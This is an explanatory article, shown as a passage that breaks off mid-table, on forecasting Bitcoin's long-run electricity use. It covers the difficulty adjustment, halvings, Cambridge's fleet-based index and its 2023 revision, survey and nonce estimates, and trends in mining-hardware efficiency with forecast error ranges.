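# Forecasting the long-run energy use of a proof-of-work network as mining hardware improves

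## How a proof-of-work network comes to use electricity

Bitcoin is a digital currency that has run since January 2009 with no bank or company in charge of its accounts. Thousands of computers each hold a full copy of the ledger, the record of every payment, and must agree on which payments to add next. They do this through proof of work, in which computers compete by trial and error to add the next batch of payments, and this competition uses electricity. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025) estimated the network's use in mid-2024 at about 138 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, roughly 0.54% of the world's electricity consumption. Forecasting that figure for 2028 or 2040 means guessing at coin prices and at machines that nobody has designed yet. The rules of the competition are easier to predict, because they are public and their schedule runs to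 about 2140.

### Hashing as a lottery

Miners, the people and firms that run the competing computers, gather waiting payments into a block. To get the block accepted, a miner puts a short summary of it, the header, through a hash function. A hash function turns any input into a number that looks random but is always the same for that input. The network accepts the block only if the number is below a threshold called the target. Nobody knows how to work backwards from a wanted result to an input that would produce it, so the miner keeps changing a throwaway number in the header and hashing again.

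Bitcoin's developer guide, *Block Chain*, explains the simplest case. A hash can take any value from 0 to 2²⁵⁶ − 1. If the target is 2²⁵⁵, half of all hashes win, so a miner needs two guesses on average. Halving the target doubles the average to four. The real target is far lower. At the end of 2024, the world's miners were making close to 800 quintillion guesses a second, or about 480 sextillion (4.8 × 10²³) per block by Cambridge Judge Business School's calculation.

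The hashrate of a machine or of the whole network is the number of guesses it makes per second. It is usually measured in terahashes per second (TH/s, a trillion guesses per second) for machines and exahashes per second (EH/s, a million TH/s) for the network.

Each guess has the same small chance of producing a valid block, however many have failed before it, so the time between blocks varies widely. *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Rises 7.61% as Weak Fees Pressure Miners* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the network went more than 98 minutes without a block late on 26 November 2026. Nothing had malfunctioned, since with blocks ten minutes apart on average, chance alone produces a gap that long about once in 18,000 blocks, or roughly every four months. The network was then running at about 1,033 EH/s, so a lone miner with a 200 TH/s machine would wait nearly a century, on average, for a first block.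 Most miners therefore join pools, which combine many machines' guesses and split the rewards in proportion to the guesses each miner contributes.

The network wastes computation on purpose, to make old payments hard to reverse. Finding a winning hash takes an enormous number of attempts, but checking one takes a single hash, so honest computers can verify the ledger with very little work. Anyone trying to reverse an old payment would have to redo the work for its block and every block since, faster than everyone else adds new ones. Cambridge Judge Business School estimated that controlling a majority of the guessing power at the end of 2024 would have taken 1.74 million up-to-date machines, which would have cost about $11 billion to buy and needed 6.1 gigawatts (GW) to run. The estimate doesn't account for the fact that nobody could obtain that many machines at once.

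The electricity goes into hashing block headers, not processing payments. A header is 80 bytes long however many payments the block contains, so a full block takes no more guessing than a nearly empty one. More payments can raise consumption only indirectly, by bringing miners more fees.

### The difficulty adjustment

If the number of machines mining Bitcoin grew tenfold and nothing else changed, blocks would arrive every minute instead of every ten. To prevent this, Nakamoto's *Bitcoin* (2008), the paper that proposed the system, makes the puzzle more difficult as hardware gets faster. The paper describes using a moving average to set the difficulty, but according to Nakamoto Institute's *Bitcoin Paper Errata and Details*, the software uses a cruder method, checking the elapsed time only once every 2,016 blocks. That is the number of ten-minute blocks in two weeks, as John D. Cook's *bitcoin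 mining difficulty* (2026) explains.

At each of those checkpoints every computer on the network makes the same calculation:

new difficulty = old difficulty × (1,209,600 seconds ÷ seconds the last 2,016 blocks took)

The 1,209,600 seconds equal two weeks. A single adjustment can at most quadruple the difficulty or cut it to a quarter. The code also contains an old off-by-one error. It times 2,015 intervals instead of 2,016, which makes blocks about a third of a second slower than intended, a difference too small to matter for forecasts.

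The difficulty rule worked in both directions in November 2026, according to figures in BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026). From 29 October to 14 November, blocks came every 11 minutes 1 second on average, and difficulty fell by 9.13%. With an easier puzzle and some computing power returning, the next 2,016 blocks took 13 days, or one every 9 minutes 18 seconds, and difficulty rose by 7.61%. Difficulty also fell after a larger shock in mid-2021, when China cracked down on mining and the hashrate dropped sharply.

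New machines speed up block production for a couple of weeks at most. They make each block harder to win, which raises the electricity used per block. The difficulty rule responds only to the timing of blocks, so the protocol sets neither a minimum nor a maximum on the network's electricity use.

Difficulty is also used to estimate hashrate, since nobody counts the guesses. Finding a block takes about 2³² guesses on average for each unit of difficulty. At the late-November difficulty of 145.09 trillion and 600 seconds per block, that works out to about 1,038 EH/s. The estimate depends on how fast blocks arrive, which varies by chance, so it has a random error of roughly 8% either way when based on one day's blocks and about 2% when based on 2,016 blocks. A single-day record in hashrate may therefore be due to chance.

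### The block reward and the halving

Miners do this work because whoever finds a block collects the block reward, which consists of newly issued coins (the subsidy) plus the fees that senders attach to the payments in that block. Bitcoin's subsidy is now 3.125 BTC. At the target pace of 144 blocks a day, that makes 450 new BTC a day, or about 164,000 a year.

Fees are currently small compared with the subsidy. Over the 2,016 blocks that ended on 27 November 2026, they came to 38.69 BTC, or about 3 BTC a day, which BTC Mining Markets calculates as 0.61% of the subsidy. They have been much larger. Gonzalez-Barahona (2021), in *Factors determining maximum energy consumption of Bitcoin miners*, took 100 BTC a day as typical of June 2021 and put the December 2017 level close to 500. A forecaster who ignores fees because they are small today is assuming they will stay small, and that assumption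 matters more with each cut in the subsidy.

Those cuts are the halvings. Every 210,000 blocks, which takes about four years, the subsidy drops by half.

| Start | First block | Subsidy per block (BTC) | New coins a year at 144 blocks a day (BTC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2009 | 0 | 50 | 2,628,000 |
| November 2012 | 210,000 | 25 | 1,314,000 |
| July 2016 | 420,000 | 12.5 | 657,000 |
| May 2020 | 630,000 | 6.25 | 328,500 |
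| April 2024 | 840,000 | 3.125 | 164,250 |
| April 2028 (expected) | 1,050,000 | 1.5625 | 82,125 |

The 2028 halving date, from Bitcoin Magazine's *Bitcoin Moves Past Halfway Point in Halving Cycle*, could slip by days or weeks because the halving happens at a set block number and the time between blocks varies. The subsidy will reach zero around 2140, with 21 million coins issued. After that, miners will earn only fees.

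The halving's effect on miners' income in dollars depends on the coin's price, which no rule governs. Income in coins is far more predictable. Gonzalez-Barahona calculates it as the number of blocks times the subsidy, plus fees. Hashrate is not in the formula, so miners as a group collect about the same number of coins however many machines run. As more machines run, each unit of hashrate earns fewer coins. When difficulty rose by 7.61% in late November, the expected subsidy income from one petahash per second (a thousand TH/s) fell by 7.08%, from 0.00046627 to 0.00043328 BTC a day, for every miner, including those who had not bought new machines.

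### From guesses to terawatt-hours

The remaining quantity is the energy each guess takes. Miners quote it as hardware efficiency in joules per terahash (J/TH), the energy a machine uses to make a trillion guesses. A lower figure means a more efficient machine.

Multiplying hashrate by J/TH gives power, because terahashes cancel and a joule per second is a watt:

TH/s × J/TH = J/s = watts

Multiplying the network's hashrate in EH/s by its machines' average energy use in J/TH gives its power draw in megawatts. A draw of 1 GW sustained for a year uses 8.76 TWh. According to the 2024 survey by Cambridge Judge Business School, the hashrate on 30 June of that year was 558.7 EH/s, and the machines then running averaged 28.2 J/TH. The product is 15,755 MW, or about 15.8 GW, which is equivalent to 138 TWh a year. This is an annualised rate, the amount the network would use if that day's conditions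 lasted for twelve months.

### Better machines, more electricity

Bitcoin mining began on ordinary personal computers. Miners then moved to graphics cards, to reprogrammable chips in 2011, and from 2013 to specialised chips that can only compute Bitcoin's hash. Each step cut the energy used per guess, and the specialised chips have kept improving. These gains have not reduced the network's total electricity use.

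According to Cambridge Judge Business School, the mining fleet's energy use per hash fell from slightly above 60 J/TH at the start of 2021 to 23.7 J/TH at the end of 2024, while the hashrate rose from 143 to 796 EH/s. Electricity consumption rose by 111%, because the network made more than five times as many guesses per second and each took about two-fifths as much energy. If the hashrate had stayed at its 2021 level, the better machines would have cut consumption to about 30 TWh a year. If the machines had not improved, the new hashrate would have needed more than 400 TWh a year. A forecast that extrapolates only the efficiency trend will therefore be far too low, and one that extrapolates only the hashrate will be far too high.

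The central question for any long-run forecast is why efficiency and hashrate are tied together like this. The pattern is not guaranteed to hold. In late November 2026 the network's hashrate was 8% lower than a year earlier, which EconoTimes called the first annual contraction since China's 2021 ban. Electricity consumption also fell over that year, unless the fleet became less efficient.

All these consumption figures are estimates. Individual sites have meters and electricity bills, but nobody adds them up, and anyone with a suitable machine and an internet connection can mine without registering. Four pools accounted for more than three-quarters of the hashrate in the second half of 2024, but pool operators count the guesses that members submit, which don't show how much power was used to make them. Cambridge Judge Business School got survey answers from 49 firms with operations in 23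 countries, 59% of them privately held. Together they covered nearly half of the network, which is a very good share for this industry. The school said its sample leaned towards the United States and probably missed much of the activity in places such as Russia. About 8% of the power that the respondents used came from off-grid sources, so even complete records from every utility would leave a gap.

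Analysts estimate the network's electricity use in two ways. A fleet-based estimate multiplies the hashrate by the fleet's average efficiency in J/TH and adds an allowance for site overhead such as cooling. A revenue-based estimate multiplies miners' income by the fraction they spend on electricity (the electricity share) and divides by the price they pay for it. Anyone can work out hashrate and income from the public ledger and the coin's market price. Fleet efficiency, the electricity share and the price of power cannot be worked out from these sources, and any error in them carries directly into the estimate.

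## Choosing what to forecast and measuring where it stands today

A forecast of Bitcoin's "energy cost" in 2030 could be in terawatt-hours, dollars or tonnes of carbon dioxide, and it could describe one day's rate, a calendar year or everything since 2009. Each version depends on different unknowns, so a forecaster has to pick one before choosing a method. The forecaster then needs an estimate of today's level, on which the best available methods differ by 10 to 20%.

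### What "energy cost" can mean

Most published figures are annualised rates. The best known come from the Cambridge Bitcoin Electricity Consumption Index (CBECI), part of the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Cambridge Blockchain Network Sustainability Index*. The centre's researchers estimate the network's power draw every day, smooth the result over seven days and annualise it.

These rates can swing widely within a year. According to Cambridge Judge Business School, the index peaked at 180 TWh in March 2024 and stood at 137 TWh at the end of June, after the April halving had cut miners' income in coins. By the end of December it had reached 183 TWh. A question about "Bitcoin's consumption in 2024" could therefore mean 137 or 183 TWh, unless it asks for the calendar-year total, which adds up the daily estimates.

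A cumulative figure also needs a start date. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance starts its running total on 18 July 2010 because it has no coin prices from before then. It estimates that all earlier consumption came to 4.74 megawatt-hours, a negligible amount. The start date also determines how much of a forecast total is already known, since a total from 2010 to 2040 includes sixteen years that have already happened and one from 2027 to 2040 includes none.

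Energy spending in dollars depends on the price of electricity as well as the amount used. Wang (2026) reports J.P. Morgan's estimate that Bitcoin miners spent $2.1 billion on energy in the third quarter of 2025, $520 million more than a year earlier. At that rate, they would spend $8.4 billion a year. That would buy about 187 TWh at $45 per megawatt-hour (MWh), the median electricity price in Cambridge's 2024 survey of miners, or about 151 TWh at $55.50, the median all-in cost in the same survey. "Energy cost" can also mean dollars per coin, which varies widely between firms. For the same quarter, J.P. Morgan put power costs at about $38,800 per coin for the mining company Cipher and $67,700 for its competitor MARA.

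Emissions depend on how power stations generate the electricity, which is harder to determine than how much miners use. Cambridge Judge Business School converted its mid-2024 estimate of 138 TWh into 39.8 million tonnes of CO₂ equivalent using the energy sources that miners reported, 46.8 million using the average power mix in the places where those miners operate, and 69.6 million using the index's older map of mining locations, last updated in January 2022.

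Emissions and electricity use can also grow at different speeds. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix* (2026) describes preliminary Cambridge results in which emissions rose only 20% between June 2024 and December 2025, because miners reported more low-carbon power. Terawatt-hours are the simplest unit to forecast, since estimates in dollars and tonnes usually start from them.

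The choice of coins used to matter more than it does now. Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, ran on proof of work until 2022. According to Mathew (2026), in *Ethereum News*, Cambridge found that Ethereum's energy use fell by 99.98% after it switched away. Before then, anyone forecasting the energy use of all proof-of-work coins had to predict whether and when Ethereum would switch. In Cambridge's 2024 survey, Bitcoin took 98.5% of the power capacity that miners reported and other coins about 1%, so for those firms, at least, a Bitcoin forecast now covers almost all proof-of-work mining.

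A forecast for the United States alone has a much less certain starting point than one for the world. EPRI, a US electricity research institute, cites a US Energy Department estimate of about 50 TWh for the country's whole cryptocurrency industry in 2024, but calls the figure uncertain because miners aren't required to report. About three-quarters of the activity in Cambridge's survey was in the United States, which would put the American share of the 138 TWh world total at roughly 104 TWh. Cambridge also mentions an outside estimate of 36%, which would put it at about 50 TWh.

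A forecast is also hard to check when its date arrives, because Bitcoin's total electricity use is estimated, not metered. For example, in July 2023 the Cambridge index showed that Bitcoin had used 104.0 TWh in 2021, but a change of method at the end of August lowered that figure to 89.0 TWh. The answer to whether Bitcoin used more than 100 TWh in 2021 therefore changed from yes to no. A well-made question names the publisher, the version of the method and the day on which to read the number. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Change Log* makes this practical by listing each version of the index.

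### How the Cambridge index works

The index is a fleet-based estimate. Nobody has a register of the machines in use, so Cambridge builds a hypothetical fleet from machines that would be profitable to run. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology* describes the steps.

Cambridge begins with a list of more than 100 Bitcoin mining machine models and the efficiency of each in J/TH. It adjusts manufacturers' figures with the help of experts, because advertised efficiency tends to be a best case. For machines released since July 2014, the list covers only the three main manufacturers, Bitmain, MicroBT and Canaan.

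Next comes the shut-off point, the J/TH above which a machine's electricity costs more than it earns. Cambridge assumes that miners pay $0.05 per kilowatt-hour (kWh) everywhere and at all times, and calculates:

shut-off point = miners' daily income ÷ (hashrate in TH/s × 86,400 seconds × price of electricity per joule)

At the end of 2024, the coin's price was $93,390, so miners earned about $42 million a day from the 450 new coins, excluding transaction fees. At 796 EH/s, the network made about 69 trillion terahashes a day, so each terahash earned about $0.00000061, enough to buy 44 joules of electricity at five cents per kWh. A machine using 15 J/TH would have earned more than its electricity cost, while an Antminer S9, a 2016 machine that uses 98 J/TH, would have earned less.

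The result depends heavily on the assumed electricity price of five cents per kWh. At eight cents, the shut-off point would have been about 27 J/TH. The S9 would have broken even at a little over two cents. Miners do not switch machines off the moment they become unprofitable, so Cambridge averages the shut-off point over 14 days.

Cambridge then makes three estimates from the machines that pass. For the lower bound, it assumes that every miner uses the most efficient machine available, and for the upper bound, the least efficient machine that still pays for its electricity. For the best guess, it uses a weighted average of all the profitable machines. To account for overhead, Cambridge assumes that a site's total power is 1.01 times its machines' power in the lower bound, 1.10 times in the best guess and 1.20 times in the upper bound. Most ordinary data centres have ratios of 1.8 or higher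 because they need more cooling and supporting equipment than mining sites.

Applying these rules to the end of 2024 gives roughly the following results, with the 44 J/TH shut-off point standing in for the worst profitable machine:

| Estimate | Assumed fleet efficiency (J/TH) | Overhead | Annualised consumption (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | 12 | 1.01 | about 84 |
| Best guess | 23.7 | 1.10 | about 182 |
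| Upper bound | up to 44 | 1.20 | up to about 370 |

The index's best guess for that date was 183 TWh. The upper bound is more than four times the lower, and Cambridge calls both purely hypothetical. They mark the limits of what is possible, so they are not a confidence interval.

Glassnode, a cryptocurrency data company, offers a simpler tool that shows how much energy the network would use if every machine were the same model. The company calls this "a gross oversimplification". At late November 2026's hashrate of 1,038 EH/s, a fleet of only Antminer S19 XP Hydros (20.8 J/TH, released in 2022) would use about 189 TWh a year. A fleet of only S23 Hydros (9.5 J/TH, released in January 2026) would use about 86 TWh. Most of the work in any fleet-based estimate is deciding where the real mix of machines falls between models like these.

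Cambridge's best guess weights each model by age. A model has a weight of 1.0 in its first year, and the weight then falls by 0.2 a year until it reaches zero after five years. Cambridge counts age from two months after release, to allow for delivery and installation. Suppose the list held three profitable models: a new one at 15 J/TH, a third-year one at 22 J/TH and a fifth-year one at 35 J/TH. Their weights would be 1.0, 0.6 and 0.2, and the average would be 19.6 J/TH. Equal weights would give an average of 24 J/TH, which would raise the electricity estimate by 22%.

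The weights come from the accounts of publicly listed mining companies, many of which write off their machines in equal steps over five years. This accounting convention may not match the machines running at the average mining site. The weights also don't account for sales, so a model that sold badly counts as much as a bestseller of the same age.

The list also needs regular updating. At the start of 2026, its latest additions dated from February 2025. If Cambridge has been slow to add newer machines, its hypothetical fleet is too old and its best guess is too high.

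### The August 2023 revision

Until August 2023, Cambridge gave every profitable machine model under five years old an equal share of the hashrate. Neumueller (2023) explains in *Bitcoin electricity consumption* that this method went wrong when the coin's price soared. The shut-off point rose, old machines became profitable again on paper, and equal weighting gave them as much of the hashrate as the newest ones. The results were particularly strange in December 2017, when most machines in the estimated fleet belonged to two series released in 2013 and 2014.

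Mining was very profitable in 2021, so the same thing happened on a larger scale. China's ban that year forced owners to move their machines abroad, where space was so scarce that even new machines sat in warehouses. Neumueller reasons that miners would have filled the limited space with their best equipment, so old machines can't have been as common as the index implied.

He checked this against the sales records of Canaan, which sold about 17 to 18% of the world's mining machines. Models released in 2021 accounted for about 45% of the hashrate that Canaan had sold since 2017. The old method gave machines less than a year old 12% of the network's hashrate at the end of 2021, and the new method gives them 21%. For machines under three years old, the new method's share is 76%, close to Canaan's 78%, while the old method's was 59%.

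This evidence is weak on its own. Canaan is a single manufacturer, and its sales figures include machines that had not yet reached a mining site and others that had already broken. For these reasons, Neumueller kept the adjustment smaller than Canaan's figures suggested.

He also used shipping records, converting the weight of mining equipment imported into the United States into hashrate and scaling it up to the world. This gave 147 EH/s, compared with growth of about 131 EH/s in the network's hashrate between March 2022 and March 2023. The calculation is rough, but it supports the idea that new machines accounted for most of the growth.

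The revision lowered the estimate of the fleet's average energy use per terahash in 2021 from 74.2 to 63.6 J/TH. This reduced estimated consumption for that year by 14%, from 104.0 to 89.0 TWh, and the estimate for 2022 fell from 105.3 to 95.5 TWh. Figures before 2021 barely changed, because hardware was then improving so fast that old machines were unprofitable under either method. The error was therefore largest when the coin's price was high, which is when newspapers and governments are most interested in Bitcoin's electricity use.

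### Asking miners and reading their blocks

Researchers can also ask miners what hardware they run instead of assuming a hypothetical fleet. Cambridge Judge Business School surveyed 49 firms, whose answers ranged from 18.0 to 71.4 J/TH, with a simple average of 30.6 J/TH. Weighting by hashrate lowered the average to 28.2 J/TH because larger firms tended to have more efficient machines. The 138 TWh estimate for 30 June 2024 uses this weighted average.

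The index gave 137.4 TWh for the same day, and Cambridge took the close match as a reason for more confidence in both. Much of the match is a coincidence. The index's fleet was more efficient, at 25.3 J/TH, which lowered its total, but that total includes 10% for site overhead and the survey's does not. Adding the same overhead to the survey result would raise it to 152 TWh, 11% above the index.

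The survey's average of 28.2 J/TH may also be too low, because the survey missed firms in places such as Russia. Miners with very cheap electricity can keep older machines running, so if the missing firms pay less for power than the ones that answered, the true average is probably higher.

Coin Metrics, a cryptocurrency data company, estimates the fleet's average efficiency from nonces, the numbers miners vary in block headers as they search for a valid block. Its *State of the Network’s Q4 2024 Mining Data Special* explains that each manufacturer's machines search through the possible nonces in their own way, so the winning nonces in published blocks form recognisable patterns. The company uses these patterns to estimate each machine type's share of the hashrate, then multiplies each share by that machine's J/TH and adds the results. Analysts used to match a new pattern to a machine by noticing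 that the pattern appeared when the machine went on sale. *State of the Network* describes a better method from 2023, which uses data taken directly from the machines.

A nonce can reveal which model of machine produced it, but not how the owner has set up that machine. In Cambridge's survey, more than half of the hashrate ran on firmware (a machine's built-in control software) that did not come from the manufacturer. Miners often install such firmware to reduce the energy their machines use per guess. If many of them do so, an estimate of energy use based on nonces and official specifications will be too high.

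Cambridge has doubted nonce data before. It added Coin Metrics' shares for two old Antminer models to its index in July 2021 but removed them in May 2022 because they seemed to overstate how many of those machines were still running.

Nonce estimates have been higher than the index at some times and lower at others. Bitcoin News' *New Study Highlights Bitmain’s S19 Mining Rigs Dominate Bitcoin Network’s Hashrate* quotes a Coin Metrics figure of 13.4 GW for May 2023, 16% below Cambridge's 15.9 GW. Cambridge's 10% allowance for overhead and its revision three months later, which cut its 2023 estimate by about 7%, explain most of that difference. Adjusting for both brings 15.9 GW down to about 13.4 GW, assuming that the revision affected May as much as the rest of the year and that Coin Metrics left out overhead.

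By November 2024 the nonce estimate was the higher one. The network's hashrate averaged 731 EH/s that month, according to TheMinerMag's *Estimating Bitcoin’s Hashprice and ASIC Market Growth*. Coin Metrics' machine shares implied 31.2 J/TH and 22.8 GW, against 20.8 GW on the index. Here too the nonce figure leaves out overhead, so the real disagreement is about twice as large as it looks:

| Date | Method | Machines only (TWh a year) | With 10% overhead (TWh a year) |
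|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Index | 125 | 137 |
| June 2024 | Survey | 138 | 152 |
| November 2024 | Index | 166 | 182 |
| November 2024 | Nonce patterns | 200 | 220 |

The nonce estimate is 21% above the index when the two are compared on the same basis. It is also hard to reconcile with the survey, because both could be right only if the fleet became about a tenth less efficient between June and November. A rising coin price can bring old machines back into use, but a tenth is a large change for five months, and the index showed a much smaller one. The nonce estimate looks too high, though probably by less than 21%.

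According to Wang, J.P. Morgan's analysts put the fleet's efficiency at 21.5 J/TH in the third quarter of 2025, down from 22 in the quarter before. That fits reasonably well with the index's 23.7 J/TH at the end of 2024.

### How large the starting error is

The hashrate contributes little to the error, since an estimate from 2,016 blocks is accurate to about 2%. Fleet efficiency contributes most of it. In mid-2024 the index and the survey were 11% apart, and the nonce data later suggested a wider gap. Overhead adds a few per cent, because the true average could easily be 1.05 or 1.15 instead of 1.10. Together, these suggest an error of about 10 to 15% either way in any current estimate, and averaging over more days does not reduce it.

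The error has changed over time, so a forecaster can't rely on one method even for the growth rate. In June 2022 the industry survey figure was 40.6 J/TH and the index figure was 41.8. In June 2023 they were 36.9 and 34.5, and in June 2024 they were 28.2 and 25.3. The 2022 and 2023 surveys came from the Bitcoin Mining Council, a trade group. The index went from slightly above the surveys to 10% below them, so the two-year trend depends on the method. Taking the starting figure from one method and the later figure from another is worse, because the difference between the methods then shows up as growth or decline.

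### The latest figure, and an old one still in use

Cambridge's most recent estimate of annualised energy use is about 190 TWh, for December 2025. Alexander Neumueller presented it at an energy conference in Dallas as an early result from the second edition of the mining report. TheEnergyMag describes it as preliminary and says that the survey behind it covers a little over half of the hashrate, slightly more than the first edition's survey did. Neumueller expected the full report later in 2026, but it had not appeared by early December.

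The 38% rise since June 2024 is also partly due to its starting date. June 2024 came two months after a halving, when the index was well below its March peak of 180 TWh. If the new survey figure leaves out overhead, as the first one did, the comparable number for December 2025 is about 209 TWh. That is 16% above the March 2024 peak, so growth over those 21 months was much slower than the 38% figure suggests.

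The 190 TWh figure needs adjusting for today because the hashrate has since fallen. The hashrate dropped 8% over the year to late November 2026, to 1,038 EH/s, so it was roughly 1,120 EH/s a year earlier. If it stayed at that level through December 2025, 190 TWh implies a fleet averaging about 19 J/TH. At 1,038 EH/s, the same fleet would use about 173 TWh a year, while a fleet at J.P. Morgan's 21.5 J/TH would use about 195 TWh. Adding 10% for overhead gives a range of 190 to 215 TWh.

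Van Rooyen (2026), in the September 2026 article *Remember when bitcoin was killing the planet?*, still puts Bitcoin's consumption at about 138 TWh a year and says it has barely changed in years. That figure is the survey result for June 2024, and by Cambridge's own estimates consumption has more than doubled since 2021. The mistake is easy to make because Cambridge's web page for the report still showed 138 TWh in July 2026.

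The hashrate alone shows that the 138 TWh figure is out of date. At 1,038 EH/s, using 138 TWh a year would require the whole fleet to average about 15 J/TH before any overhead. TheMinerMag lists that as the efficiency of the Antminer S21 Pro, a leading machine of 2024, so machines more efficient than the S21 Pro would have to offset every older one still running. If the true figure is 190 TWh, a forecast that starts from 138 TWh will be about a quarter too low in each year and in the cumulative total, even if every later growth rate is right.

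## Forecasting hardware efficiency

A long-run forecast needs an efficiency estimate for machines that nobody has built yet. The best hardware has improved at very different speeds in different periods, so the estimate depends heavily on which years the forecaster extrapolates from. The forecaster must also estimate how quickly the machines in use catch up with the best ones on sale.

### From 877,193 J/TH to 9.45

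The table lists some of the most efficient hardware at different dates. The entries up to March 2020 come from Song and Aste's *The cost of Bitcoin mining has never really increased* (2020).

| Date | Hardware | J/TH |
|---|---|---|
| October 2007 | ARM Cortex A9, a general-purpose processor | 877,193 |
| September 2009 | ATI 5870M, a graphics chip | 264,550 |
| August 2011 | X6500, built on reprogrammable chips | 43,000 |
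| January 2013 | Canaan Avalon, an early specialised miner | 9,351 |
| September 2014 | ASICMiner BE300 | 187 |
| June 2016 | Antminer S9 | 98 |
| May 2018 | 8 Nano Compact | 51 |
| March 2020 | Antminer S19 Pro | 30 |
| 2022 | Antminer S19 XP Hydro | 20.8 |
| End of 2024 | Best machine in Cambridge's lower bound | 12 |
| January 2026 | Antminer S23 Hydro | 9.5 |
| April 2026 | SEALMINER A4 Ultra Hydro | 9.45 |

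Song and Aste fitted an exponential curve to the data up to 2020 and found that efficiency had doubled about every ten months. That is a fair average for the whole period, but the pace slowed sharply. J/TH halved roughly every five months between August 2011 and September 2014, then about every 25 months until March 2020, so the ten-month figure was already out of date when the paper appeared. Extrapolating it from the S19 Pro gives 0.2 J/TH by April 2026, but the best machine launched that month used nearly fifty times as much.

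Neumueller noted in 2023 that progress had slowed noticeably since 2020, and blamed the physical limits of chipmaking. Later machines support this. From the S19 Pro to the A4 Ultra Hydro, J/TH fell 17.5% a year, halving about every three and a half years. Even this rate slightly overstates the improvement, because the S19 Pro is air-cooled and the A4 Ultra Hydro is water-cooled. Comparing the S19 Pro with the best air-cooled A4, which uses 10.9 J/TH, gives a halving time of just over four years.

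Much of the rapid early improvement in efficiency came from gains that miners could make only once, first by switching to chips that do nothing but hash and then by having them made in better factories. According to Neumueller, the smallest features on mining chips shrank from 130 nanometres in 2013 to 5 nanometres in recent models. By 2013 other industries had been using much finer processes for years, so mining firms could catch up quickly. Now that their chips are near the leading edge, they have to wait for the whole semiconductor industry to advance.

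The leading manufacturers' efficiency figures are also close together. TheEnergyMag's *The Hidden Message of Bitmain's S23 Rollout* (2025) reports that Bitmain announced the S23 Hydro at 9.7 J/TH, and Bitmain's manual for the finished product gives 9.5 J/TH, measured at the wall socket. Auradine promised 9.8 J/TH for 2026, according to The Block's *Auradine unveils new Teraflux bitcoin mining ASICs, claiming 9.8 J/TH efficiency* (2025). Bitdeer (2026) lists its A4 Ultra Hydro at 9.45 J/TH with a tolerance of ±5%, which is larger than the gap between the three firms' figures.

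### What lowers the energy per guess

A chip uses energy mainly by charging and discharging its wires and transistors as they switch between 0 and 1. The energy per switch is roughly proportional to the capacitance (how much charge the parts hold at a given voltage) times the square of the voltage. Smaller transistors have less capacitance. Lowering the voltage saves more energy than lowering the capacitance by the same percentage, since a 10% cut in voltage reduces the energy per switch by about 19%.

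Lowering a chip's voltage saves energy but makes its transistors switch more slowly, so a miner needs more chips for the same hashrate. If the voltage falls too far, each guess takes so long that the energy lost to current leaking through the transistors cancels the saving. The best voltage therefore depends on the prices of both chips and electricity. A miner with cheap electricity may prefer to run fewer chips at a higher voltage.

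Manufacturers often announce a chip's efficiency at its lowest-power setting, which a complete machine doesn't match. In January 2026 Bitdeer (2026) reported 6 to 7 J/TH for its SEAL04-1 chip in an "ultra-power-saving mode". Three months later, its best machine with SEAL04 chips used 9.45 J/TH, 35 to 58% more. Machines use more because power supplies lose some energy as heat, control boards use a little, and buyers want more hashrate from each machine than the lowest-power setting gives. Using these chip figures to forecast machine efficiency would put energy use per hash about a third too low.

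Water cooling removes heat faster, which lets a manufacturer pack more chips into one box or run them harder, but it doesn't automatically lower J/TH. The air-cooled version of Bitdeer's A4 Pro produces 336 TH/s and the water-cooled version 680 TH/s, and both use 10.9 J/TH.

Firmware can make machines that miners already own more efficient by lowering the voltage and tuning each chip separately, with some loss of hashrate. Such firmware was already widespread in the 2024 survey by Cambridge Judge Business School, so today's fleet figures probably include much of this gain.

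### How far the gains can go

Any ordinary chip has a minimum energy use because erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, a bound known as Landauer's limit. A mining guess takes about 128 rounds of arithmetic, each with roughly 2,000 elementary logic operations. If every operation erased one bit, a trillion guesses would need about 0.0007 J. Today's best machines use more than ten thousand times that much energy to make the same number of guesses.

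The estimate is crude, but even if it is off by a factor of ten in either direction, Landauer's limit is irrelevant to a forecast for 2036. Practical limits will constrain efficiency much sooner, because transistors need far more than the minimum energy to switch reliably and each new manufacturing process costs more than the last.

Chipmakers still have some room to improve energy efficiency. *IBM goes sub-1nm, develops 0.7nm-class technology* (Shilov, 2026) reports that in June 2026 IBM presented a process up to 70% more energy-efficient than its 2-nanometre one. If a mining chip achieved the full 70% gain, its J/TH would fall by 41%. IBM's method uses two silicon wafers instead of one, which will probably make it expensive, and a laboratory process takes years to reach mass production.

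IBM had shown its 2-nanometre technology in 2021, five years earlier. Two more steps of the same size in the next ten years would cut the best mining machine's energy use from 9.45 to about 3.3 J/TH.

### Putting a range on the best machine

A single figure for 2036 is of little use without some idea of how wrong it could be. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how forecast errors grow with the forecast horizon and tested the result on cost data for 53 technologies, including transistors and beer. They repeatedly chose a past date, made a forecast from the data available then, and compared it with what happened.

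Their model is a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of a technology's cost changes by a steady amount, the drift μ, plus a random shock with standard deviation K. A shock shifts every later year too. In an ordinary trend line, by contrast, costs return to the line after a bad year. If a forecaster estimates μ and K from the last m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the expected squared error is:

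K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term comes from accumulated shocks. The τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated drift, which matters more the further ahead the forecast goes. The factor (m − 1)/(m − 3) accounts for estimating K from only a few observations.

Farmer and Lafond found that real errors were larger than this formula predicts, because good years tend to follow good years and bad years follow bad ones. They added a parameter θ for this effect, and 0.63 fitted their data best. The standard deviation of the error, measured in logarithms, then becomes:

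K × √(A\* ÷ (1 + θ²)), where A\* = −2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²) × (τ + τ²/m)

For mining machines, the fall from 30 J/TH in March 2020 to 9.45 J/TH in April 2026 gives m = 6 and μ = −0.193 a year. The list of best machines has too many gaps to estimate K reliably, but Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies also vary more, with K ≈ 0.02 − 0.76μ, which gives K ≈ 0.166 here. The 80% ranges below assume that errors are normally distributed.

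| | 2 years ahead (2028) | 10 years ahead (2036) |
|---|---|---|
| τ + τ²/m | 2.67 | 26.7 |
| A\* | 5.27 | 64.0 |
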